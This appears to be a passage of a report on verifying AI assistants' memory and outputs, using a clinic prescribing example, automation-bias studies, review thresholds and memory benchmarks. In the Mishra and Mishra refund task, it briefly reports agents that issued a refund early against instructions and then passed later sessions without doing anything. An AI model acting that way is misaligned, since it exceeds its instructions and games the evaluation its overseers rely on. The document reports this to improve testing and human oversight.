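After each task in MemGuard, a model scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on whether it finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps worked, and whether the lesson drawn from it would apply elsewhere. MemGuard converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. For example, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 become 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.75. A lesson becomes active if the average is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. If the result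 is close to the cut-off or the scores disagree, the model may review the attempt again, focusing on evidence and risk. MemGuard rejects lessons that fall short, keeps them as provisional, or stores them as warnings.

The store keeps the score, confidence, label and time of each verdict. Searches rank well-supported lessons higher, and when two lessons conflict, the verdicts are used to help choose which to keep. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Qwen-3.5-Plus succeeded 44.2% of the time without memory, 52.0% when the verifier only filtered new lessons, and 58.4% with MemGuard. With the other three models, keeping the verdicts added only 1.1 to 1.6 points over filtering alone, so most of the gain over no memory came from the filter.

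The labels from MemGuard's verifier matched the researchers' in 83% to 86% of 800 cases. In a larger comparison with known results, the verifier had a false positive rate of 9.3% when judging whether the agent had completed its task. In one audit, MemGuard's later steps kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons from becoming active. The tests didn't cover medicine or finance. A clinic could use such scores for the assistant's own notes, such as how to fill in a referral form, but they shouldn't replace a nurse's confirmation of an allergy.

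### Whether models check more when their memory is bad

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open model would detect a doubtful record and look up the original by itself. The model answered questions about past sessions using a correct memory summary, a corrupted one or none, and it could always search the original archive.

| Memory supplied | Searched the archive | Correct answers |
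|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.1% |
| Correct | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Corrupted | 65.6% | 10.0% |

The model checked slightly less often when its memory was corrupted, and it answered fewer questions correctly than with no memory. The percentages are consistent with about 90 questions, so the difference in checking would be only about six questions. The safer conclusion is that corrupted memory didn't prompt more checking.

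The researchers then tested versions of the model trained to succeed despite misleading instructions. After the full training, the model searched the archive in 74.4% of cases with corrupted memory and 66.7% with correct memory. Its accuracy with corrupted memory rose only to 13.3%, so even when it searched, it often failed to find the right answer or used the summary instead. The experiment used a small model, and larger ones may be less likely to accept a corrupted summary. Until an operator has tested its own model, the harness should control when checks happen.

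### What checking costs

A check in code adds almost no delay, but a check by a second model holds up the answer while that model reads the draft and its evidence. Citation tests need one model call per claim for each criterion, so testing a note with 20 citations for both relevance and support would take 40 calls. Sampling an answer 50 times takes about 50 times as much compute. MemGuard added between 1,000 and 2,500 tokens and 5 to 15 seconds per task compared with having no memory, but it had less overhead than the other memory methods because the agent needed fewer steps.

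If an operator has the model retry until a draft passes instead of dealing with flags, wrong answers have more chances to get through. Suppose the model gets a hard question wrong four times out of five. The verifier from the first example would pass 20% of the wrong drafts and 90% of the correct ones, so a wrong answer gets through 16% of the time on a single attempt. If the model keeps trying until a draft passes, the user gets a wrong answer 47% of the time (0.16/0.34, since 34% of all drafts pass). The clinic should allow one or two retries at most and record how many each answer took.

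False alarms are often the biggest drawback of automatic checks. At a clinic with 200 requests a day, the single verifier would flag 27 answers, 19 of them correct. Two verifiers would flag about 45, more than 35 of them correct. Each false alarm delays a patient or takes a few minutes of someone's time. The clinic can reduce false alarms by using the stricter checks only where an error would be dangerous, such as new prescriptions, and using a simple rule to check appointment reminders.

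## Sending doubtful cases to a person

When a check fails or a case looks doubtful, the system escalates it to someone with the authority to change the result. In the clinic, that is a doctor or the pharmacist. Operators already rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

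### Choosing which cases to escalate

An operator can decide which cases to send to a person by how much harm the action could do, regardless of how likely the draft is to be correct. Abbas and colleagues compare a request to rewrite a meeting note with a request to carry out an action on a customer's account. The user can rewrite a bad note, but the account action may be impossible to undo. Under this rule, the clinic's harness would send every new prescription to the pharmacist, even if it passes all the checks, and send appointment reminders straight to patients. The rule is easy to code because the harness can check which action the assistant has requested. The drawback is that most of the prescriptions the pharmacist reviews will be correct.

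The harness can also send a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. If the confidence score is good, the error rate among released answers falls as the operator escalates more cases. Systems differ in how well this works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

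A model's stated confidence can be misleading. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that an amendment had replaced. An operator who sent a person only the verdicts with confidence below 9 would have missed all of these errors.

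Disagreement between verifiers is another useful sign that a case is doubtful, especially if the verifiers work differently. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test of verifiers on clinical agents' work that contained deliberate faults. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The clinic should therefore send a draft to a person if either kind of check flags it, even if the other passes it.

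All these rules miss confident mistakes in routine cases that pass every check, so the operator also needs random audits. With the single verifier described earlier, about 1.2% of released answers are wrong. If the pharmacist checks ten released answers a day, five days a week, the audit will find about seven wrong answers in three months. That is too few to protect many patients directly, but it gives a rough estimate of how many errors the other rules miss.

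### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, L the cost of the error, c the cost of a review, and r the share of errors that the reviewer catches. A review prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth doing when

p > c / (rL)

Suppose a review takes the pharmacist 3 minutes, and a wrong referral form takes staff 40 minutes to sort out. If the pharmacist caught every error, the clinic should review forms with more than a 7.5% chance of being wrong (3/40). If the pharmacist caught only about a third of errors, as doctors did in an experiment described below, the threshold would rise to 22.5%, and fewer forms would be worth reviewing, because each review would save less time on average.

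With the weights used earlier, a dangerous prescription counts as 4,000 minutes, 100 times as much as a clerical slip. The threshold falls to 0.075% if the reviewer catches every error and to 0.225% if the reviewer catches a third of them. A confidence score would have to be extremely accurate to separate drafts with a 0.1% risk from those with a 0.3% risk, so the clinic should send all new prescriptions to the pharmacist.

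Abbas and colleagues object to weighing severe harm against other losses. Their framework, RADE (risk-adjusted deployment efficiency), adds up losses such as wasted staff time, but sets a maximum probability for severe clinical errors that applies however much the system saves elsewhere. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error and the clinic permits 0.1%. A pharmacist who reviews every draft must still catch 90% of the dangerous ones to meet that limit. If they catch a third, 0.67% of all drafts still go through with a dangerous error. In that case the clinic needs better checks before the review, or it shouldn't use the assistant for prescriptions.

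### What the pharmacist needs to see

Suppose the doctor's September request renews the metformin at the old dose by mistake. The assistant drafts the renewal as asked and adds doxycycline, a non-penicillin antibiotic, for the sinus infection. The harness finds that the metformin dose differs from the chart and sends the case to a person.

If the pharmacist saw only the draft, they would have little reason to object, because 1,000 mg twice a day is a common dose. The review can help only if the screen also shows the evidence.

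| On the screen | In this case | What the pharmacist can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for escalation | The draft's metformin dose differs from the chart | Where to look first |
| Source record | Penicillin allergy (hives); June kidney result | Whether both drugs suit this patient |
| Stored fact, with date and origin | Metformin 500 mg twice a day, ordered by the doctor on 5 June | The current dose, and whom to ask about it |
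| Changes since the last prescription | Metformin doubled; doxycycline added | The "renewal" would undo the June reduction |

The pharmacist can now ask the doctor whether the increase was intentional. They can also see that the June kidney result is three months old and request a new one.

The source record matters most when the draft leaves something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial products that write notes from consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. When Fox and colleagues asked model judges whether a note had omitted anything, the judges did little better than chance.

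The judges improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The clinic could use the same method to give the pharmacist a checklist of allergies, kidney function and current drugs. However, the two versions of this method still detected only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, so the pharmacist also needs one-click access to the chart.

### How often professionals accept wrong advice

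Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested it in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given the model's ordinary advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

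The trial compared bad advice with good advice and doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone, so part of the gap may come from losing the help that good advice gives. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

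Physicians' judgments of the citations strongly predicted whether they deferred to the model. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to say its sources supported it.

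Reviewing drafts, which is closer to the pharmacist's job, produced worse results. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Participants sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, epocrates reports. Yet 90% of participants called the drafts trustworthy.

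Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

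There is less evidence about lawyers. In a randomised study at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote memos and then had 20 minutes to revise them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the study shows that students accepted worse text but doesn't measure how often they missed mistakes. In software, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

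Some studies of real decisions found no such over-reliance. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores about defendants. The scores had at most a modest effect, and one study found that their influence declined over time. However, these scores are much simpler than a fluent draft, and judges may have had other reasons to disregard them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

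### Changes to the screen that help

The best direct evidence comes from a trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

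The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from the effect of the ratings. The ratings also depend on models, which often make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer might make physicians less careful. The clinic could base its warnings on the chart wherever possible.

General warnings were less effective. Scientific American reports on an experiment in which a warning about AI's accuracy had no significant effect on how often people checked its answers to maths problems. Some participants said they already trusted AI at maths, and some blamed the time limit. The 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial didn't fully protect physicians from over-relying on AI either.

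*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem. In a study that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased advice. The pharmacist can check a note like "dose taken from today's request; the chart gives 500 mg" more easily than a paragraph defending the higher dose.

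*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did decide first, and many still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model. Working out every prescription from scratch would also take the pharmacist longer, so the clinic might ask for this only with high-risk drugs.

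Showing the relevant source text can make review faster. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students work on legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original document cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but an AI summary changed neither time nor quality. Giving students both saved less time than highlighting alone. The clinic could highlight the kidney result in the chart, but the pharmacist might then overlook important text that the software hadn't marked.

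### How much review a clinic can manage

With 200 requests a day, the clinic's verifier flags about 27. If there are also 40 new prescriptions and 10 random audits, the pharmacist may have up to 77 cases to review. At 3 minutes each, that takes almost four hours.

Review can cancel out the time that drafting saves. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that correcting AI drafts may take longer than writing replies from scratch (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). At a New York health system, software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 75 health professionals in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used only 19.4% of the drafts. An operator can save reviewers some work by generating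 drafts only when someone is likely to need them.

Time pressure may make reviewers' mistakes worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with help from an AI system that was not a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

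It is less clear how well people catch errors when errors are rare. The experiments above planted errors in half of the cases, or in 4 of 18 drafts, far more than a good assistant would make. As the assistant improves, fewer of the flagged drafts are wrong, and a pharmacist who approves nearly all of them may start to read less carefully. If so, the experiments overstate how many errors people catch in practice. The clinic can measure this by occasionally adding a faulty prescription for an invented patient to the queue and having the harness block that prescription from leaving the clinic.

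### When review is more than a formality

Critics of human review argue that it mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. A law that requires only that a person be present can encourage this. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias as a concern and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But if a rule requires only a signature, a pharmacist with 20 seconds per case and no patient chart could comply without protecting anyone. Biro and colleagues' results suggest that even qualified reviewers in a calm setting can miss most errors.

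The same research also shows that people catch errors under some conditions. Physicians nearly always resisted wrong advice when they looked at its sources and found no support. Case-specific ratings improved physicians' reasoning. Larger mistakes were easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

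Even after noticing a problem, the experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings. The clinic's screen should therefore require a decision on the specific conflict, such as "keep 500 mg", "change to 1,000 mg" or "ask the doctor", instead of offering a single "approve" button. The pharmacist also needs the power to stop a prescription and enough time to use it. If faulty prescriptions submitted as tests still get through, the clinic can't count the review as a safeguard.

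### Schemes that set oversight by risk

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse the decision, and how much clinical judgement the output needs. The lowest tier includes drafting discharge summaries, which a clinician still reviews. The middle tier includes summarising guidelines and patient histories, where the output may inform a clinician's thinking but not directly determine treatment. The highest tier includes drug doses and ventilator settings, which the framework would restrict to research or formal pilots.

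A hospital can apply these tiers without calculating anything, but a single category of task may contain very different risks. The framework puts discharge summaries in the lowest tier partly because staff can easily spot errors in them. The audit that Fox and colleagues cite casts doubt on this, since nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. Conversely, a clinic that applied the framework literally would put an unchanged metformin renewal in the same tier as a new infusion for a patient in intensive care.

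RADE instead sets oversight for each request based on the chance of an error, its consequences and the cost of review, so it could treat the unchanged renewal and the doubled dose differently. But few operators have the estimates it needs, and an operator can make a weak system look acceptable by giving errors little weight. Abbas and colleagues therefore want operators to count harm to patients as well as their own liability, publish the figures they use, and meet the limits on severe errors for every affected group.

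Neither scheme has been tested in practice. Six specialists agreed on the intensive-care tiers after reviewing literature up to January 2025, and present the tiers as a hypothesis for future studies. RADE is a conceptual proposal without experiments. AMV-Guard, the program that decides when to recheck a stored fact, is based on similar reasoning and has been tested in simulations, but without a human reviewer. A clinic that adopts either scheme would have to find out for itself whether its pharmacist catches more dangerous prescriptions as a result.

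## How to test whether an added layer improves reliability

To find out whether a layer makes its prescriptions safer, the clinic has to run the same model on the same cases with the layer on and with it off, and change nothing else. If it only compares errors before and after adding a memory store, it can't tell whether a drop came from the store, from a better model the developer released that month, or from having fewer patients with complicated histories.

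### The comparison that isolates a layer

For a memory store, the clinic needs five versions of the assistant.

| Version | What the model receives | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The request and the standing rules | How often the model is right without any store |
| Raw history | As much of the patient's past conversations as fits | Whether the store beats simply sending everything |
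| Full layer | The records the store selects | The result to compare with the others |
| One part removed | The same, but without the rules for stale facts, for example | What that part contributes |
| Correct records | The right records, picked by a pharmacist | How well the model would do with a perfect store |

Operators can easily forget to compare a memory system with the same model given the raw history, which often does as well or better. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on questions that no single record answers, such as how many of an employee's business trips went abroad. The systems answered between 30% and 48% correctly. The same model reached 58% with a plain keyword search, 80% with the whole history and 96% with only the relevant records. The people and places were fictional, so a model without memory could only have guessed, and an operator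 who used that as the only comparison would have judged all four memory systems successful.

Removing one part at a time can show that a part does harm. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents a store of facts that overwrites old values, a vector search over past sessions, or both. On tasks where a fact had changed, agents with only the fact store succeeded 75–100% of the time, depending on the kind of work. Agents with both succeeded only 50–80% of the time, because the search returned values that the fact store had overwritten.

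The clinic should also test each part by itself, because if two verifiers catch the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless.

### Cases that can show a difference

A memory test doesn't reliably measure memory if the model can get the answer some other way. In one of Mishra and Mishra's tasks, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. A later session may change the amount. In the final session, the customer asks for the refund without naming a figure. A program confirms beforehand that the amount appears nowhere in that request or in the starting database. Without memory, the agents failed every task of this kind. On the easiest of these tasks, every type of memory raised success to between 55% and 100%.

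Even so, in early runs some agents issued the refund in the first session, against instructions, and then passed the last session without doing anything in it. The researchers fixed this by counting only changes made during the session being scored.

In *DolphinBench*, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) test each task for leaks by running it four times. An agent has to pass twice with the relevant messages and fail twice without them. In one task, the user asks for a small latte to pick up, and the right café depends on a remark in an earlier conversation. The request doesn't hint at a stored preference, as "Which café does the user prefer?" would, so the agent has to realise that its memory matters. The researchers work for Mem0, which sells a memory system, but an operator can use their method with any product.

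The clinic's test set should include several kinds of case:

- Unchanged fact: the penicillin allergy from March.
- Changed fact: the metformin dose before and after June.
- Implied change: the ibuprofen advice after the June kidney result.
- Conflict: a hospital letter and the chart give different doses.
- Missing fact: nobody has asked the patient about allergies, so the assistant should ask.
- No memory needed: a request that contains everything, to check that the layer does no harm.

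The clinic should report each group separately. If 95% of the cases involve facts that never changed, a store that always returns the oldest dose could still score 95% overall. The clinic should also repeat the test as the store fills up. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Neuromem* by asking questions after each 20% of the conversations.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 cases with the layer off and then on.

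| | Right with the layer | Wrong with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 885 | 15 |
| Wrong without it | 40 | 60 |

The layer fixes 40 errors and causes 15, so accuracy rises from 90.0% to 92.5%, a net gain of 2.5 points. McNemar's test asks whether luck could explain this. It ignores the 945 cases in which the layer made no difference. If the layer had no real effect, the other 55 should split about evenly between fixes and breaks, like coin tosses. With f fixes and b breaks, the test statistic is

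(f − b)² / (f + b) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The same net gain can also be noise. With 240 fixes and 215 breaks, accuracy would again rise by 2.5 points, but the statistic would be only 1.4. When there are few disagreements, the operator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight fixes and one break. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Very small differences are impractical to resolve. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two models disagreed on 241 questions and split them 121 to 120. Determining which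 was better would take roughly 2.4 million questions.

McNemar's test counts every break equally, regardless of how harmful it is, so someone has to read all 15. Suppose one break involves amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, while the other 14 and all the fixes involve appointment times. Under the earlier weights, the layer causes 114 points of harm and prevents 40. Reading the breaks may also reveal a common cause, such as one badly built key, that a programmer can fix in an afternoon.

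Some breaks will be random. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, ran one system twice on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and eight verdicts changed between runs. When the judge model graded the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed. Before concluding that the layer caused a break, the clinic can rerun that case several times with and without the layer.

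Chanhnourack also compared a full retrieval system with a simpler one. The full system answered 474 questions correctly and the simpler one 454. The full system corrected 23 of the simpler system's errors but missed 3 questions that the simpler system had answered correctly. In 18 of the 23 corrected cases, the simpler system had not supplied all the evidence. Chanhnourack rejected a proposed verifier because it repaired three wrong answers but spoiled 11 of 58 correct ones in a control set. Testing the verifier only on known failures would have missed those 11 new errors.

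All 500 questions were also used to develop the system, so even the figure of 474 may be optimistic. The clinic should set aside some cases that its programmers never see.

### Why a good average can mislead

An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time will get eight runs in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step job without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Both figures assume that the runs or steps are independent.

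Repeated attempts often aren't independent. Suppose the assistant gets half of the cases right every time and the other half right 80% of the time. Its average is still 90%, but it gets a case right eight times in a row 58% of the time. Steps can also depend on each other, because an agent may correct an earlier mistake, or an early mistake may spoil everything after it.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this with 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

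| Model | Average success | Succeeded at least once in 20 | Succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5 and the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only 0.03% of tasks. Its failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, which helps an operator who can identify those tasks and send them to a person. Kimi-K3's average success rate was 9 points lower than Claude Opus 5's, but the share of tasks it completed in every run was 30 points lower.

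An operator with a limited budget has to choose between more cases and more runs of each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M cases and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M

τ² is the variance in the chance of success between cases, and v is the average run-to-run variance within a case. More runs of each case shrink only the second term. For the assistant above, τ² is 0.01 and v is 0.08. Running 100 cases ten times each gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while running 1,000 different cases once gives 0.9 points. The clinic should therefore use most of its runs on different cases, and repeat a smaller set to find out which ones are unreliable.

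*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources across repeated runs, as well as whether it gets similar results, because varying steps make its work harder to audit.

### What a clean record establishes

If the layer makes no dangerous error in 300 cases, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

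The clinic would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, which would take about three years at 40 new prescriptions a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

Unsafe systems can easily pass small tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. A test with 313 prompts would find no harmful output 73% of the time.

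The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If reviewers catch only a third of dangerous errors, as in the study of drafted replies to patients, a clean record over 300 cases only supports an upper bound of about 3%. The clinic can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on dangerous situations, such as patients with an allergy who need an antibiotic, though the resulting bound applies only to those cases.

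### What general memory benchmarks measure

Operators who can't yet run their own tests tend to rely on public benchmarks. The oldest in the table is LoCoMo, which consists of questions about ten long conversations. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) moved from chats to the work of web agents. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) uses PrecisionMemBench, which scores systems only on which records a search returns.

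| Benchmark | Size | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1,986 questions; vendors usually report 1,540 | Answers about long conversations | Many errors, and each conversation fits in a modern context window |
| LongMemEval (S version) | 500 questions; about 115,000 tokens of history each | Recall, dates, updated facts and declining to answer | The history still fits in a modern context window |
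| LongMemEval-V2 | 451 questions; 25 or 115 million tokens | What an agent learns about websites from past tasks | Web tasks only |
| MemoryAgentBench | 2,071 questions; 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens | Retrieval, learning from examples, long-range understanding, dropping outdated facts | Adapts many tests that were not written for memory systems |
| PrecisionMemBench | 89 cases; a store of 35 records | Whether the search returns the right records and no others | Very small |

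LoCoMo has the best-documented faults. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found that its answer key was wrong on 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari model that appears nowhere in the conversation, and another gives the wrong date for "last Saturday". penfieldlabs builds a competing memory product, but *LazyMem* (2026) independently found a similar error rate, with 19 wrong answers in 314 questions.

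The grading is also lenient. When penfieldlabs submitted deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, the judge model accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted most vague answers. So an assistant that said only that the patient "takes a diabetes drug" might pass a question about the dose.

MemoryAgentBench tests how a model handles outdated facts by presenting a true statement, then a contradictory one, and instructing the model to prefer the later one. The later statement is false in the real world, a drawback shared by some of the stale-fact tests described earlier.

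LongMemEval-V2 has stronger controls. The same model answers every question from whatever evidence the memory system returns, so differences in score come from the memory system. The best of the leading models tested scored 14.1% when given only the questions. The best memory method scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the strongest ordinary retrieval system.

### Vendors' disputed scores

Mem0 and its competitor Zep both publish comparisons. The table combines the figures from Mem0 with those from Zep's *Agent memory built for production*.

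| Benchmark | Published by | Mem0's score | Zep's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Mem0 | 92.5% | 80–83% |
| LoCoMo | Zep | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| LongMemEval | Mem0 | 94.4% | 71.2% |
| LongMemEval | Zep | 90.4% | 90.2% |

The 19-point gap between the two LongMemEval scores for Zep comes at least partly from the model that wrote the answers. Mem0 labels its figure for Zep "GPT-4o", which is an old model. Zep's 94.7% on LoCoMo is above 93.6%, which penfieldlabs calculated as the maximum for a perfect system graded against the faulty answer key. A lenient judge or a corrected key could explain this, but a difference of a few points at that level means little.

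The dispute began when Mem0 published a score of 66% for Zep. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly, and reported 75% after correcting a mistake in its own first calculation. *LoCoMo*, by another vendor, Hebb Mind, cites an audit that cut an 84% claim by Zep to 58%. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that users have had trouble reproducing Mem0's results too. Zep's most useful point was that Mem0's best version scored about 68% in Mem0's own test, below the baseline of about 73% from sending the model the entire conversation.

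Other scores differ because vendors calculate them differently. Chanhnourack found that one company reported 94.87% on LongMemEval by averaging its category scores, although it had answered 468 of 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. Another project claimed 481 correct answers, but its files show that it used a version of the benchmark containing only the relevant conversations, which removes most of the search problem.

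### Finding the record and giving the right answer

A good search score doesn't guarantee good answers. On tasks with changed facts, Mishra and Mishra found that the agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the vector search had put it in the context. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the program that traced the values missed some that the agent had reformatted.

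A memory layer can also find nearly all the required records by returning too much. In PrecisionMemBench, Mem0 returned 99% of the required records, but only about 6% of what it returned was relevant. Flynt's own system, Tenure, scored 100% on both measures, which is less impressive because Flynt also designed the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the extra records lead to worse answers. That depends on the records, since an outdated medication dose is much more dangerous than an unrelated preference.

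The form of the evidence also matters. On LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini answered 4.5% of questions without any history, 65.3% with full recordings of the relevant tasks, and 86.3% with recordings cut down to the relevant moments plus added notes.

*EvalMem* (2026) locates errors by checking separately whether the needed fact is in the store, whether the search returns it, and whether the model can answer when given the correct evidence. Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, search failures affected 22.1% of questions, storage failures 7.7% and answering failures 6.5%, with some questions affected by more than one type. The storage check needs care because an evaluator who misses a stored fact will attribute the error to the wrong step. An ordinary storage check missed 29.8% of the facts that were present, and an improved one missed 4.4%.

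Results on one benchmark may not hold on another. Mem0 beat keyword search on LongMemEval, 84.0% to 78.6%, but lost to it on the questions in *MemDerive*. The clinic can use public scores to rule out weak products, but it needs its own cases to choose among the rest.

### From replay to live use

The clinic can then test the layer in four stages, each closer to real care. Before each stage, it should write down the passing criteria, such as a net gain of at least 2 points and no new dangerous errors.

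1. Replay. The clinic runs the five versions on past cases, using only the records available on the day. If the September test includes an October note saying "stayed on 500 mg", the answer has leaked. A pharmacist should grade the drafts, because the doctor's original decision may have been wrong.
2. Silent running. The assistant drafts prescriptions for today's patients, but staff don't see them. This exposes problems that replay misses, such as lab results that arrive late or patient numbers that don't match. It can't show how a doctor would react to a draft.
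3. Controlled trial. The clinic randomly assigns doctors to work with the layer on or off and compares the outcomes. Assigning patients instead would be simpler, but a doctor who learns from the layer's warnings may then treat the other patients differently as well.
4. Monitoring. After launch, the clinic tracks audit results, verifier flags, corrections by staff and complaints, and keeps a way to switch the layer off.

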